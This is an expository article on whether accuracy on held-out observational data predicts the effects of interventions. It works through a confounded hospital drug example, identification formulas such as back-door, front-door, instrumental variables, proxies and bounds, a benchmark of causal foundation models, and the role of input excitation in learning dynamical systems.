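# Does accuracy on held-out observational data predict accuracy about the effects of interventions?

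## Two kinds of prediction and how each is scored

Researchers and companies build predictive models from records such as hospital charts, sales logs, recordings of neurons or counts of active genes. The model uses measured features of a case to predict another feature, for instance whether a patient will die within a year. People eventually want to use the same model to predict the effect of an intervention, such as prescribing a drug, raising a price or silencing a gene. The question here is whether good predictions of new records are a reason to trust a model's predictions about interventions.

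Accuracy on held-out observational data is a reason to expect accuracy about the effects of interventions only under certain conditions, mostly about how the data came to be recorded, and that accuracy cannot show whether the conditions hold. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives an example. A previous hospital stay helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but that does not mean keeping such patients out of hospital would save lives.

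### Records and interventions

People who build a predictive model usually fit it to one part of their records, the training data, and keep the rest, the held-out data, only to check its predictions. This check measures observational accuracy, which is how well the model predicts unseen cases that come from the same process as its training data, when no experimenter has set any of the variables. The check requires very little knowledge of the subject. Hernán and colleagues point out that once somebody has chosen the inputs and the output, all that is needed is a large dataset, an algorithm and a metric.

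An intervention, which biologists call a perturbation, sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it. It is usually written do(X = x), where the do-operator distinguishes making X equal x from merely seeing that it does. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows the distinction with two dice, of which an observer learns only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is zero. If somebody overwrites the reported sum with a 2, whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six. A model fitted to games where the sum was reported correctly would predict the difference correctly in every held-out game with a sum of 2, but would be wrong in about five in six of the games where somebody had changed the sum to 2.

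Interventional accuracy is how well a model predicts what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, scored against the results of real experiments. Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, argues that this doesn't need a category of its own, because causal inference and ordinary prediction both generalize from cases with known outcomes in one domain to another domain where the outcomes are unknown. That seems right, and the difficulty lies in that generalization. Held-out records are a fair sample of the cases a model will meet in ordinary prediction, but they may not be for an intervention, because the people who received a treatment in the records can differ from those who would receive it under the new policy.

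### A drug that goes to the sicker patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe and half mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient dies with probability 0.50 without the drug and 0.40 with it. For a mild patient the figures are 0.10 and 0.05. The drug lowers the risk in both groups, and the hospital's records look like this:

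| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A model whose only input is whether the patient received the drug can do no better than predict a 33% risk of death for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 33% of new patients with a predicted risk of 33% die, as do 18% of those with a predicted risk of 18%. Testing the model on held-out data from this hospital will not reveal a fault in them, however large the dataset.

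But if we use the model to estimate the drug's effect, it implies that treatment adds 15 percentage points to the risk of death. If the hospital treated everyone, the death rate would be 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 22.5%. If it treated no one, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 30%. Treating everyone instead of no one would lower the death rate by 7.5 points, so the model has the sign of the effect wrong.

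The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Below are four models for the same hospital, with the scores they would get on a very large number of new records. Each model is the best possible given its inputs.

| Model's inputs | Brier score on new records | Predicted effect of treating everyone (points) | Error about the effect (points) |
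|---|---|---|---|
| None (25.5% for everybody) | 0.190 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Treatment | 0.184 | +15 | 22.5 |
| Severity | 0.163 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Treatment and severity | 0.162 | −7.5 | 0 |

Adding treatment to the empty model improves its score on the records but triples its error about the drug's effect. The model with severity alone cannot represent any effect of treatment, yet its score is within about 0.001 of the best. In this hospital, the model that predicts the records most accurately also gets the drug's effect right, but only because severity was available as an input.

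### What the drug does, in symbols

A patient's potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Researchers can observe only one of these for each patient, a limitation known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). They therefore usually can't determine individual effects and estimate averages instead. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, here −7.5 points. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same average among patients with the same measured characteristics, here −10 points for severe patients and −5 for mild ones.

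Three equations can describe the same hospital. Severity depends on chance, treatment depends on severity and chance, and death depends on severity, treatment and chance. A set of equations like this, which gives each variable as a function of its causes, is a structural causal model. Running the equations unchanged produces the hospital's records. To find the result of do(treatment = 1), one replaces the equation for treatment with "treatment = 1" and leaves the others unchanged.

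An intervention is assumed to leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail, for example when a treatment changes how patients behave or how they report the outcome. If it fails, even a correct description of the hospital without the intervention gives wrong answers about what happens when someone intervenes.

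### Averaging within severity groups

Severity is a confounder in this example because it is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, which makes them associated even where the treatment has no effect. The raw comparison is misleading because 80% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The overall death rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33% among treated patients and 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 18% among untreated patients.

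The repair is to compare treated with untreated patients inside each severity group, and then to average the two differences using the mix of severity in the whole population:

average treatment effect = 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.075

Epidemiologists have used this calculation since the 1840s under the name of direct standardization, as Wang and colleagues note. It works on real data too. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) goes through a well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Surgeons had operated on 77% of the patients with large stones but only 24% of those with small ones. Within each group surgery did better: 93% against 87% for small stones, and 73% against 69% for large. Standardizing those counts to the overall mix of stones gives roughly 83% for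 surgery and 78% for the puncture, almost exactly the raw figures swapped over. (That is still only an estimate, since stone size need not be the only thing that guided the surgeons.)

The calculation needs some patients of each kind in each treatment group. Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each treatment in the data. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the figure of 0.50 would have to come from another source.

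It also needs the severity column. If all the patients at another hospital were alike and the drug really did raise their risk of death from 18% to 33%, that hospital's records without severity would match the original hospital's in every respect. No one could tell from the records whether the drug was helpful or harmful. This is why Stith and colleagues say it is impossible to test the assumption that the measured characteristics account for every such common cause.

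Adjusting for every available variable can also give the wrong answer. Hernán and colleagues use the example of smoking in pregnancy and its effect on infant deaths. Birthweight strongly predicts death, but smoking itself affects birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of non-smokers, so adjusting for birthweight can make smoking look protective. Deciding to adjust for severity but not birthweight requires medical knowledge, which the held-out score does not supply.

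### Confounding by indication

Medical researchers call the hospital's problem confounding by indication, which means that the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. It is a particular danger in intensive care, where doctors often choose a therapy according to how ill the patient is (*When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*). Researchers can adjust for severity if it is recorded, but *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers in drug safety, lists disease severity among the things that routinely collected data often capture incompletely. As the reporting guideline RECORD-PE (*The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*) notes, the doctor also acts on the prognosis they expect for the patient. Some of that expectation may never be recorded in the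 chart.

The bias can also make a drug that lowers survival overall look beneficial. In a constructed example from Bareinboim and colleagues, some people are naturally resistant to a disease, and this resistance tends to cause high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe a drug to people with high blood pressure, and it helps those who are resistant but harms everyone else. Survival is 74% among people who take the drug and 32% among those who do not, but it would be 25% if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did.

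A randomized trial removes the problem because chance, not the doctor's expectations, decides who receives the treatment. In a large trial at the imaginary hospital, half the patients in each arm would be severe cases, and the death rates would be 22.5% with the drug and 30% without. The treatment-only model predicted 33% and 18%. Although it was perfectly calibrated on the records, it is off by 10.5 percentage points in one arm and 12 in the other. Comparing its predictions with the trial's death rates in this way gives an interventional score. The same one-input model would have been right if it had been fitted to the trial's data. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes randomized trials as the only data sources for which purely predictive methods suffice for predictions about interventions.

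A small simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how treatment assignment affects the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients. It creates 500 patients whose average treatment effect is close to −0.5. When a hypothetical doctor who knows each patient's individual effect treats only those the treatment will not harm, the treated patients do better than the untreated by 2.17. When a doctor assigns treatment to the same patients by coin flip, the difference is −0.55.

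### Interventional questions and strict counterfactuals

An interventional question is about what happens to units of a certain kind if they receive a treatment. A strict counterfactual is about one unit whose outcome is already known, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which a player wins $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. Guessing heads rather than tails doesn't change the expected winnings, but a player who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

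Trials answer interventional questions but generally not strict counterfactual ones. This is because, as Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, randomization reveals the distribution of outcomes with treatment and the distribution without it, but not how each person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. In a perfect trial on the severe patients, 50 per 100 die without the drug and 40 per 100 die with it. That result is consistent with the drug saving 10 people and harming nobody, in which case every patient who died on it would have died anyway. It is also consistent with the drug saving 50 people and killing 40 others, in which case all 40 would have lived without it.

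Many papers use "counterfactual" for both kinds of question. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) uses it for the expected outcome among patients with given characteristics if all of them received a treatment, which is an interventional quantity. Much of cell biology uses the word the same way. *PerturBench* (2024), a benchmark for models of how cells respond to perturbations, describes its predictions as counterfactual and scores them on averages over separate populations of control and perturbed cells. *HarmonyCell* (2026) also aims to predict a "counterfactual distribution" and evaluates the population's mean response. In *scCBGM* (2026), one test of counterfactual accuracy holds back the stimulated cells of one immune subtype and predicts them from unstimulated cells of that subtype. These are all reasonable tests of interventional accuracy, but none checks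 what would have happened to a particular cell.

The loose usage is a bigger problem when the question is about an individual case. Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera would record under a chosen maneuver, and their developers often present the results as counterfactual. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, object that the standard procedure gives the model only the footage from before the maneuver. If another car later emerged from a side street in the real drive, the model has no information about it and can produce a plausible video in which the street stays empty. Such a video is at best an interventional prediction. To measure how far these predictions are from the true counterfactuals, they used a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same world with a different maneuver, which is impossible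 on a real road. The direct predictions of two world models failed to match the reruns.

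## Checking whether the data can determine the effect

Collecting ten times as many records from the imaginary hospital would not have made up for a missing severity column. An evaluator can check for this problem before anyone fits a model.

### Two systems with identical data

Suppose X and Y are standard normal variables with correlation 0.8. Here are two structural causal models that produce such data. H, E₁ and E₂ are unobserved, independent standard normal variables.

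- Model A: X = E₁ and Y = 0.8X + 0.6E₂
- Model B: X = √0.8 H + √0.2 E₁ and Y = √0.8 H + √0.2 E₂

In model A, X causes Y. In model B, the hidden variable H causes both, and X has no effect on Y. X and Y have the same means, variances and correlation in both models, and these fully determine a bivariate normal distribution, so the two models' data are statistically identical. The best prediction of Y from X is 0.8X in both, with an R² (the share of Y's variance that the prediction explains) of 0.64. Any worse predictor would also score the same on both.

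If somebody sets X to 2, the mean of Y is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in model A but stays at 0 in model B, because X does not appear in model B's equation for Y.

Models that produce the same observational distribution are observationally equivalent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) argues that a procedure that uses only this distribution receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same number and cannot be right in both when the effects differ. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the 0.8 more precise, and a larger network can at best learn the same line.

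An effect is identified when the data distribution and the stated assumptions together determine a single value for it. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) express this as the condition that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the observed variables must also give the same value for the effect. Models A and B fail that condition unless some assumption excludes one of them.

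The sign can be wrong too. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, published an example in October 2026 with three equations, in which P is a common cause and each E is independent standard normal noise:

P = E₁, Z = P + 0.1E₂, Y = 2Z − 3P + 0.1E₃

Intervening to raise Z by one unit raises Y by 2. But in the observational data, Z is high mostly when P is high, and P lowers Y by more than Z raises it. A regression of Y on Z alone therefore has a slope of 2 − 3/1.01 = −0.97, with an R² of about 0.90. Over 400 simulated datasets of 400 observations each, that slope had a standard deviation of 0.016. The regression fits well and the slope is estimated precisely, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of intervening on Z. Adding P to the regression gave an average slope of 2.00, and randomizing Z gave 1.99.

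In the example with a correlation of 0.8, X could have any causal slope, positive or negative, if a hidden cause is strong enough to explain the difference between that slope and the observed one. A true slope of −2 is possible only if the hidden cause accounts for at least 96% of the variance of X. (In the example from Nee and colleagues, P accounts for 99% of the variance of Z.) Extreme errors therefore require extreme confounding, which is useful to know when an analyst can only estimate a range for the effect.

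### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pairs like A and B are the normal case. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers: associations (seeing), effects of interventions (doing) and strict counterfactuals (imagining). The second layer "collapses" to the first if every structural causal model that reproduces a system's observational distribution also reproduces all of its interventional distributions. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers almost always remain distinct. In practice, as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's older saying "no causes in, no causes out" suggests, inferring the effects of interventions from observational data generally requires causal assumptions.

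"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. The possible models form a continuous space, and the models for which the layers collapse take up zero volume in it. Such models exist, but a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being one of them, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal.

The theorem is about a whole layer, so where there is no collapse, the observational data leave at least one interventional distribution undetermined, but it may not be the one of interest. Real systems also aren't drawn at random, so zero-volume conditions can occur. For example, a hospital that assigns a drug by coin flip makes treatment exactly independent of prognosis, which is a zero-volume condition. But the records alone can't establish that independence, so somebody has to know that the drug was assigned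 by coin flip.

The original theorem concerns variables with finitely many values. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) extends the approach to infinitely many variables. It also shows that no statistical test, even one that uses experimental data, can verify any condition that would let someone infer arbitrary counterfactuals from interventional data.

Even a very flexible neural network generally cannot learn the effects of interventions from observational data alone. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks fed with random noise. It proves that for every structural causal model there is a neural one that matches it on all three layers. It also proves that fitting observational data almost never singles out that neural model, because the systems for which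 a match on the first layer guarantees a match on the second again have measure zero. Thomas uses this result to criticize the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that large models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Thomas argues that, whether or not the models converge, a representation learned from observational data alone cannot answer interventional questions in general.

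Xia and colleagues address this problem by supplying a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a mark wherever two variables may share a hidden cause. They then train two networks to respect the diagram and reproduce the data, while making the effect as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other. If both networks give the same effect, the diagram and the data identify it. If the effects differ, the networks are a pair like A and B.

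### Missing overlap, hidden confounding and what one experiment adds

Two different faults in a dataset can leave an effect undetermined. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) distinguishes them in a theorem about controllers, such as robots, that learn from recorded demonstrations. In this setting, a world model predicts what would follow each action the controller might take.

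The first fault is missing overlap. A demonstrator always chooses action 0, and the outcome is always 0. In one possible world, action 1 would also give 0, and in another it would give 1. The records are the same in both. (A machine whose input nobody ever varied has the same problem.)

The second fault is hidden confounding. Suppose the demonstrator sees a coin flip that the records omit, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the outcome equals the action. In another, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. Both worlds produce the same records, half showing action 0 with outcome 0 and half showing action 1 with outcome 1. But forcing action 1 would always produce outcome 1 in the first world, and would be followed by outcome 1 only half the time in the second. Both actions are common in the records, so the data would pass a check for overlap.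 Having the demonstrator try a wider range of actions would fix the first fault but might not fix the second.

Yu also calculates the value of an experiment in a small example. Action 0, the only action in the records, always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner that has only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its average loss compared with the best choice is (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case average loss is at least 1/4. Copying the demonstrator has a worst-case loss of 1/2. A single trial of action 1 shows which world the learner is in, so it can then choose without any loss.

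One trial is enough there because the outcomes have no noise and there are only two candidate worlds. In the coin example, if a forced action 1 gives outcome 0, the coin must determine the outcome, but an outcome of 1 leaves both worlds possible. If the coin did determine the outcome, ten 1s in a row would happen about once in a thousand attempts. The number of trials needed also depends heavily on the size of the intervention. Nee and colleagues compared two candidate mechanisms with average responses x and x/(1 + x), which are almost the same when x is small. They found that, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, an experimenter would need 8 measurements at x = 1 and 332,510 at x = 0.05 to have a 95% chance of ending up at least 95% sure of the true mechanism.

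### Formulas that identify an effect

When an experiment cannot be run, the analyst has to rely on assumptions. Given a causal diagram, the analyst can apply the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning an expression that contains a do-operator into one that needs only observational data. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives complete procedures, meaning that they find such an observational expression whenever the diagram allows one. Bynum and colleagues note that assumptions outside the diagram, such as linearity, can sometimes identify an effect that the diagram alone does not. A wrong diagram produces a wrong formula, and the procedure does not detect the error.

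*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) sets out four formulas that give a single value for an effect, and several kinds of bounds for cases where none of the formulas does. The versions below are for the average effect of a treatment T (0 or 1) on an outcome Y. They also work within each group of units that share measured characteristics.

Back-door adjustment is the calculation that worked in the hospital once severity was available. For a recorded confounder U,

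E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_u E[Y | T = t, U = u] × P(U = u)

Adjusting for U requires overlap, meaning that each value of U occurs among both treated and untreated units. It also assumes that, among units with the same U, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It fails when another common cause of treatment and outcome is not recorded, or when the treatment affects U, as smoking during pregnancy affects birthweight.

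If U is missing, front-door identification can sometimes replace it with a mediator M, a variable through which the treatment has its whole effect:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ_m P(M = m | T = t) × Σ_s E[Y | M = m, T = s] × P(T = s)

Suppose the drug saves lives only by clearing an infection. The infection clears in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones, whatever their severity. Clearing it lowers the risk of death by 20 points, from 50% to 30% for severe patients and from 25% to 5% for mild ones. As before, half the patients are severe, and doctors treat 80% of those and 20% of the rest. As a result, 30% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients die, so the drug looks harmful. But within each of these two groups, patients whose infection cleared die 20 points less often than those whose infection did not. Multiplying that difference by the drug's effect on clearing, 0.75 − 0.25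 = 0.5, gives the true effect of −10 points, without any data on severity. If sicker patients clear infections less easily, however, severity confounds the effect of clearing on death, and the formula is wrong. It is also wrong if the drug affects survival in any other way.

An instrumental variable I is something that changes who gets treated and has no other connection with the outcome. The formula is a ratio, the Wald ratio:

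effect = (E[Y | I = 1] − E[Y | I = 0]) / (E[T | I = 1] − E[T | I = 0])

Suppose the original hospital draws lots to decide which doctors get a reminder about the drug. The reminder raises the share of patients who get the drug from 30% to 70%, and the death rate falls by 3 points. Dividing the change in deaths by the change in treatment gives −3/0.4 = −7.5 points, the right answer. This assumes that the reminder affects deaths only through the drug and that no doctor reacts by doing the opposite. Even then, the ratio is the average effect among patients whose treatment the reminder changed. If it had changed the treatment of severe patients only, the ratio would be −10. Using the ratio as the effect for all patients requires the further assumption that those whose treatment changed respond like the rest. Dividing by the change in treatment also magnifies errors. If the reminder also made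 doctors more watchful, and that alone saved one patient in 100, the ratio would be −4/0.4 = −10. If the reminder changed the share treated by only 2 points, the same additional effect would put the estimate off by 50 points.

Proxies are noisy measurements of a hidden confounder. The proximal method needs two of them. Z may be related to treatment but must not affect the outcome directly, and neither treatment nor Z may affect W. The analyst looks for a "bridge" function h_t that satisfies

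E[Y | Z = z, T = t] = E[h_t(W) | Z = z, T = t] for every z

and the average effect is then E[h₁(W) − h₀(W)]. Roughly speaking, the way W varies with Z reveals how badly W measures the confounder, and the bridge corrects for it. With yes-or-no proxies, this comes down to two equations in two unknowns for each treatment group. If the original hospital had lost its severity column but kept two independent tests that were each right for 80% of patients, the calculation would return −7.5 points exactly. Putting the same two tests into an ordinary adjustment, as if they were severity itself, would give +4.4 points. The method fails if a proxy has a direct effect it should not have. It also becomes unstable if the proxies barely track the confounder, because the two equations are then nearly the same equation.

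Sometimes no assumption strong enough for a single value is believable, and the honest answer is a range. For a yes-or-no outcome, the widest range (the Manski bounds) assumes nothing about how the treatment came about:

lower bound = −P(T = 1, Y = 0) − P(T = 0, Y = 1)
upper bound = P(T = 1, Y = 1) + P(T = 0, Y = 0)

The lower bound is the effect if every treated survivor would have died without the drug and every untreated patient who died would have lived with it. In the hospital, the range is −42.5 to +57.5 points. It is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can never show whether the effect is positive or negative. A valid instrument can narrow the range.

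Another way to narrow the range is to use a sensitivity model, which limits how strong the hidden confounding can be. The analyst picks a number Γ and assumes that knowing the hidden cause would change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. With Γ = 1, the range shrinks to the raw difference, which is +15 points in the hospital. The range first includes zero at a Γ of about 1.8, so a moderate hidden influence on prescribing could account for all of the apparent harm. Severity actually changes the odds by a factor of 4, and at that value the range is −24 to +47 points, which contains the true effect. These bounds fail if the real confounding is stronger than the chosen Γ, and the analyst cannot learn from the data how strong it is.

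### CausalIDView

Several groups have recently tried to do all this with a single pretrained network. A causal foundation model trains on a huge number of simulated datasets, each from a different structural causal model, and then estimates effects from a new dataset without further training. The choice of which systems to simulate now determines the assumptions. Bynum and colleagues make this explicit by counting an effect as identified if some estimator in a given class comes within a set margin of the truth, with a set probability, over systems drawn from a stated prior. This definition covers practical cases that the textbook one misses, such as a small sample, but the guarantee depends on how well the prior matches the real system. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) applies the same approach to bounds, with a prior that covers all structural causal models with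 discrete variables.

Jung and colleagues built a benchmark, CausalIDView, to test how these models' predictions depend on which variables they receive. They simulated 40 worlds, each with 50 measured characteristics, a treatment, an outcome, a confounder, a mediator, an instrument and two proxies. An estimator learns from 1,024 units and predicts the treatment effects for 100 others. Each view has the same units, treatments, outcomes and true effects, but gives the estimator different extra variables, for example the confounder in the back-door view and the mediator in the front-door view. All four formulas lead to the same effects in the simulator, so differences in score between views come from the information provided rather than from a change in the problem.

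The score is the square of PEHE, the root mean squared error of predicted treatment effects across units. Computing it requires knowing the true effects. The first three columns below show results for causal foundation models. The last column is for TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction on tables, which Jung and colleagues used to estimate the quantities in the matching formula. For the back-door view, the last column shows their best-scoring variant.

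| View | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM | TabPFN with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door | 0.208 | 0.360 | 0.233 | 0.143 |
| Front-door | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.154 |
| Instrument | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.258 | 0.336 |
| Proxies | 0.243 | 0.347 | 0.240 | 0.181 |

The ranking of the three foundation models changes from view to view, and each is the best of the three in at least one view. The predictor with an explicit formula scores best in every view except the one with the instrument. True effects in these worlds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so predicting the average effect for everybody would score about 0.25, and predicting no effect for anybody would score about 0.50. CausalFM's winning score with the instrument is therefore no better than predicting the average effect, and two of the foundation models' scores are worse than predicting no effect.

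The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN. They received the extra variables as ordinary inputs, without labels identifying instruments or proxies, and they did not receive the mediator in the front-door view. CausalFM has a version made for the front-door case, but it still came last there.

A cleaner test used TabPFN throughout. Jung and colleagues first gave it only the measured characteristics and treatment, then added the extra variables as ordinary inputs, and finally used it inside the matching formula. The formula gave the lowest error in all four views. Adding the variables as ordinary inputs reduced the error in three views but increased it in the view with the instrument. This shows directly that even a good predictor with the right variables has to use them according to their causal roles.

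Prediction quality matters once the formula is chosen. With the front-door formula held fixed, the error was 0.233 with XGBoost (a standard method based on decision trees), 0.227 with a small neural network and 0.154 with TabPFN. This is consistent with a mathematical bound that, under suitable conditions, links a model's error on observed outcomes to its error about effects.

Formulas can also fail badly. As Jung and colleagues weakened the instrument, the error of TabPFN with the Wald ratio rose from 0.336 to about 19 million, because the ratio was dividing by numbers close to zero, while CausalFM's error stayed at about 0.25. CausalFM also overtook TabPFN in the proxy view at the most severe setting, with an error of 0.301 against 0.442. But steadiness can be a bad sign. When Jung and colleagues doubled the true effects, Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. CausalPFN's estimates,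 by contrast, changed when they reversed the direction of the confounding, even though the effects stayed the same.

On more realistic data, no method was consistently best, and the choice of procedure mattered even for the same predictor. In a simulation based on a job-training study, TabPFN's squared error was about ten times as large with one back-door procedure as with another (456 million against 43 million, in squared dollars). A further test used three real randomized trials, with an "outcome" measured before treatment began, so the true effect was zero for everyone. The procedure that did best with TabPFN on this test was one of the two that did badly on the job-training data. A method that tends to shrink its estimates towards zero would do well on such a test even if it estimated nonzero effects poorly.

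### Before looking at a score

An evaluator can do most of the following without running the model.

1. Write down which variable somebody will set, to what value, for which units, and which outcome counts. If "treated" covers several different doses, or if treating one unit changes the outcome of another (as vaccination does), the formulas above do not apply as they stand.
2. Find out how the treatments in the data came about, preferably from the people who chose them. List what they knew at the time and compare it with the columns in the dataset. Anything they used that has no column is a possible hidden confounder.
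3. Draw the causal diagram and look for an identification formula. Then add the most plausible hidden common cause and look again. If the formula disappears, the estimate rests on that cause being absent, and somebody should be prepared to defend this.
4. Count how many treated and untreated units there are of each kind, and check how far any instrument moves the treatment. For CausalIDView, Jung and colleagues required treatment probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, and an instrument that shifted the probability by at least 0.10 for about 95% of units. Those were checks on a simulator, and a real analysis may need stricter ones.
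5. For a pretrained causal model, ask which systems its developers simulated, and whether the model knows which column is the instrument or the mediator.
6. If no formula survives, compute bounds, and work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the decision. A held-out score cannot narrow those bounds, however good it is.
7. Look for the cheapest intervention that would turn out differently under the explanations still standing, and estimate how many measurements it needs. If the number is closer to 8 than to 332,510, run the experiment first.

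## Data in which the input never varied, or varied in only one way

Without overlap, the data may not determine an effect even when no variables are hidden, as with the demonstrator who always chose action 0. The same problem arises when a continuous input stays at one value, as in recordings of resting brains, or always moves together with another variable.

### An input that stayed at zero

Suppose the state x of a system changes over time according to

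dx = [f(x) + b·u]dt + σ dW

Here f(x) is the drift, the average rate at which the state changes when nobody interferes. An experimenter can control the input u, such as the current through a stimulating electrode, and the gain b is how strongly the input affects the state. The last term is random noise of size σ.

Over a short time step Δ, the change in x has a normal distribution with mean [f(x) + b·u]Δ and variance σ²Δ. The log-likelihood of a recording, which measures how well a candidate f and b account for it, is therefore (apart from a constant)

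−Σ (change in x − f(x)Δ − b·u·Δ)² / (2σ²Δ)

The gain b appears only in the product b·u, so if the input u was zero at every step, every value of b fits the recording equally well, however long the recording is. If f is known, the Fisher information about b in the recording is ΔΣu²/σ², and the inverse of this number is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate of b can have.

If f(x) = x − x³, the system has two stable states, at −1 and +1. Without noise, a steady input moves it from −1 to +1 only if b·u is greater than 0.385. With a gain of 0.6, this takes an input above 0.64, but with a gain of 1.45, an input of 0.27 is enough. An input of 0.4 would therefore move only the system with the higher gain. Yet the two systems' recordings at u = 0 have exactly the same distribution, so a model with the wrong gain would score as well on held-out recordings at u = 0 as one with the right gain.

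A nonzero input can be just as uninformative. If u was 1 throughout, the recording determines the sum f(x) + b but not how to divide it. If a controller always set u = −kx, the recording determines f(x) − bkx, and a different b with a suitably different f would fit equally well. A hospital that sets every dose from the patient's current blood pressure by a fixed rule produces data of this kind, because the dose varies a great deal but never independently of the patient's state.

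### Input excitation and coverage

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds models of dynamic systems from records of their inputs and outputs. Engineers in this field use the term input excitation for variation in the controlled input that is rich enough to reveal how the system responds to it. How rich it has to be depends on the system. Suppose the output depends on the last two inputs:

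y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2)

If the input is constant, we can estimate only the sum of the coefficients, b₁ + b₂. If it alternates between +1 and −1, we can estimate only b₁ − b₂, because each input is the opposite of the one before. If it switches at random, we can estimate both coefficients. Estimating all the coefficients of a system with a longer memory requires a more varied input.

Excitation is different from coverage of the system's states. Left alone, the system with two stable states spends nearly all its time near one of them, so a passive recording contains little information about the drift in between. A longer recording can add some, because noise will occasionally carry the state across, but it cannot help estimate the gain, because the input still doesn't vary. Excitation serves the same purpose for a continuous input as overlap does for a yes-or-no treatment.

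*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation that separates excitation from coverage. The paper is about large networks pretrained on brain recordings from many people. Researchers usually judge these networks on how well they fill in masked parts of a signal, forecast it or support classification. To be useful for planning brain stimulation, however, a network must predict, after very little calibration, how a new person will respond.

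The researchers simulated 80 systems with two stable states, each with its own gain, barrier and tilt towards one side. They used 60 for training and held out 20. They trained two neural networks with the same architecture to predict the drift, one on trajectories where the input u stayed at zero and the other on the same number of trajectories driven by random pulses. For each held-out system, they froze both networks and fitted only three numbers describing that system, using between 2 and 100 calibration points. About half of these points came from periods with a noticeable input. For comparison, they also fitted a cubic equation of the correct form to the calibration points alone.

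The main score, controlled-flow error, is the root mean squared error of the predicted drift over a grid of states and inputs. The network pretrained on driven data had a lower error than the passive one at every calibration size. In one held-out system with 20 calibration points, the passive network predicted nearly the same drift with a strong input as with none. It still correctly predicted that a strong pulse would move the system to its other stable state, though it predicted the switch later than it happened. It would therefore have passed a test that recorded only whether the system switched.

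Pulses vary the input and also push the system into states it rarely visits, so the driven network had two advantages at once. García Alanis and colleagues therefore trained two more networks. One saw the states from the driven trajectories, but with the input set to zero and the drift to match (coverage alone). The other saw the states from the passive trajectories, but with varied inputs (excitation alone). These are the errors with two calibration points, averaged over five runs:

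| Pretraining data | Controlled-flow error | Error in the energy landscape without input | Error in the probability of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 3.12 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Excitation alone | 1.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

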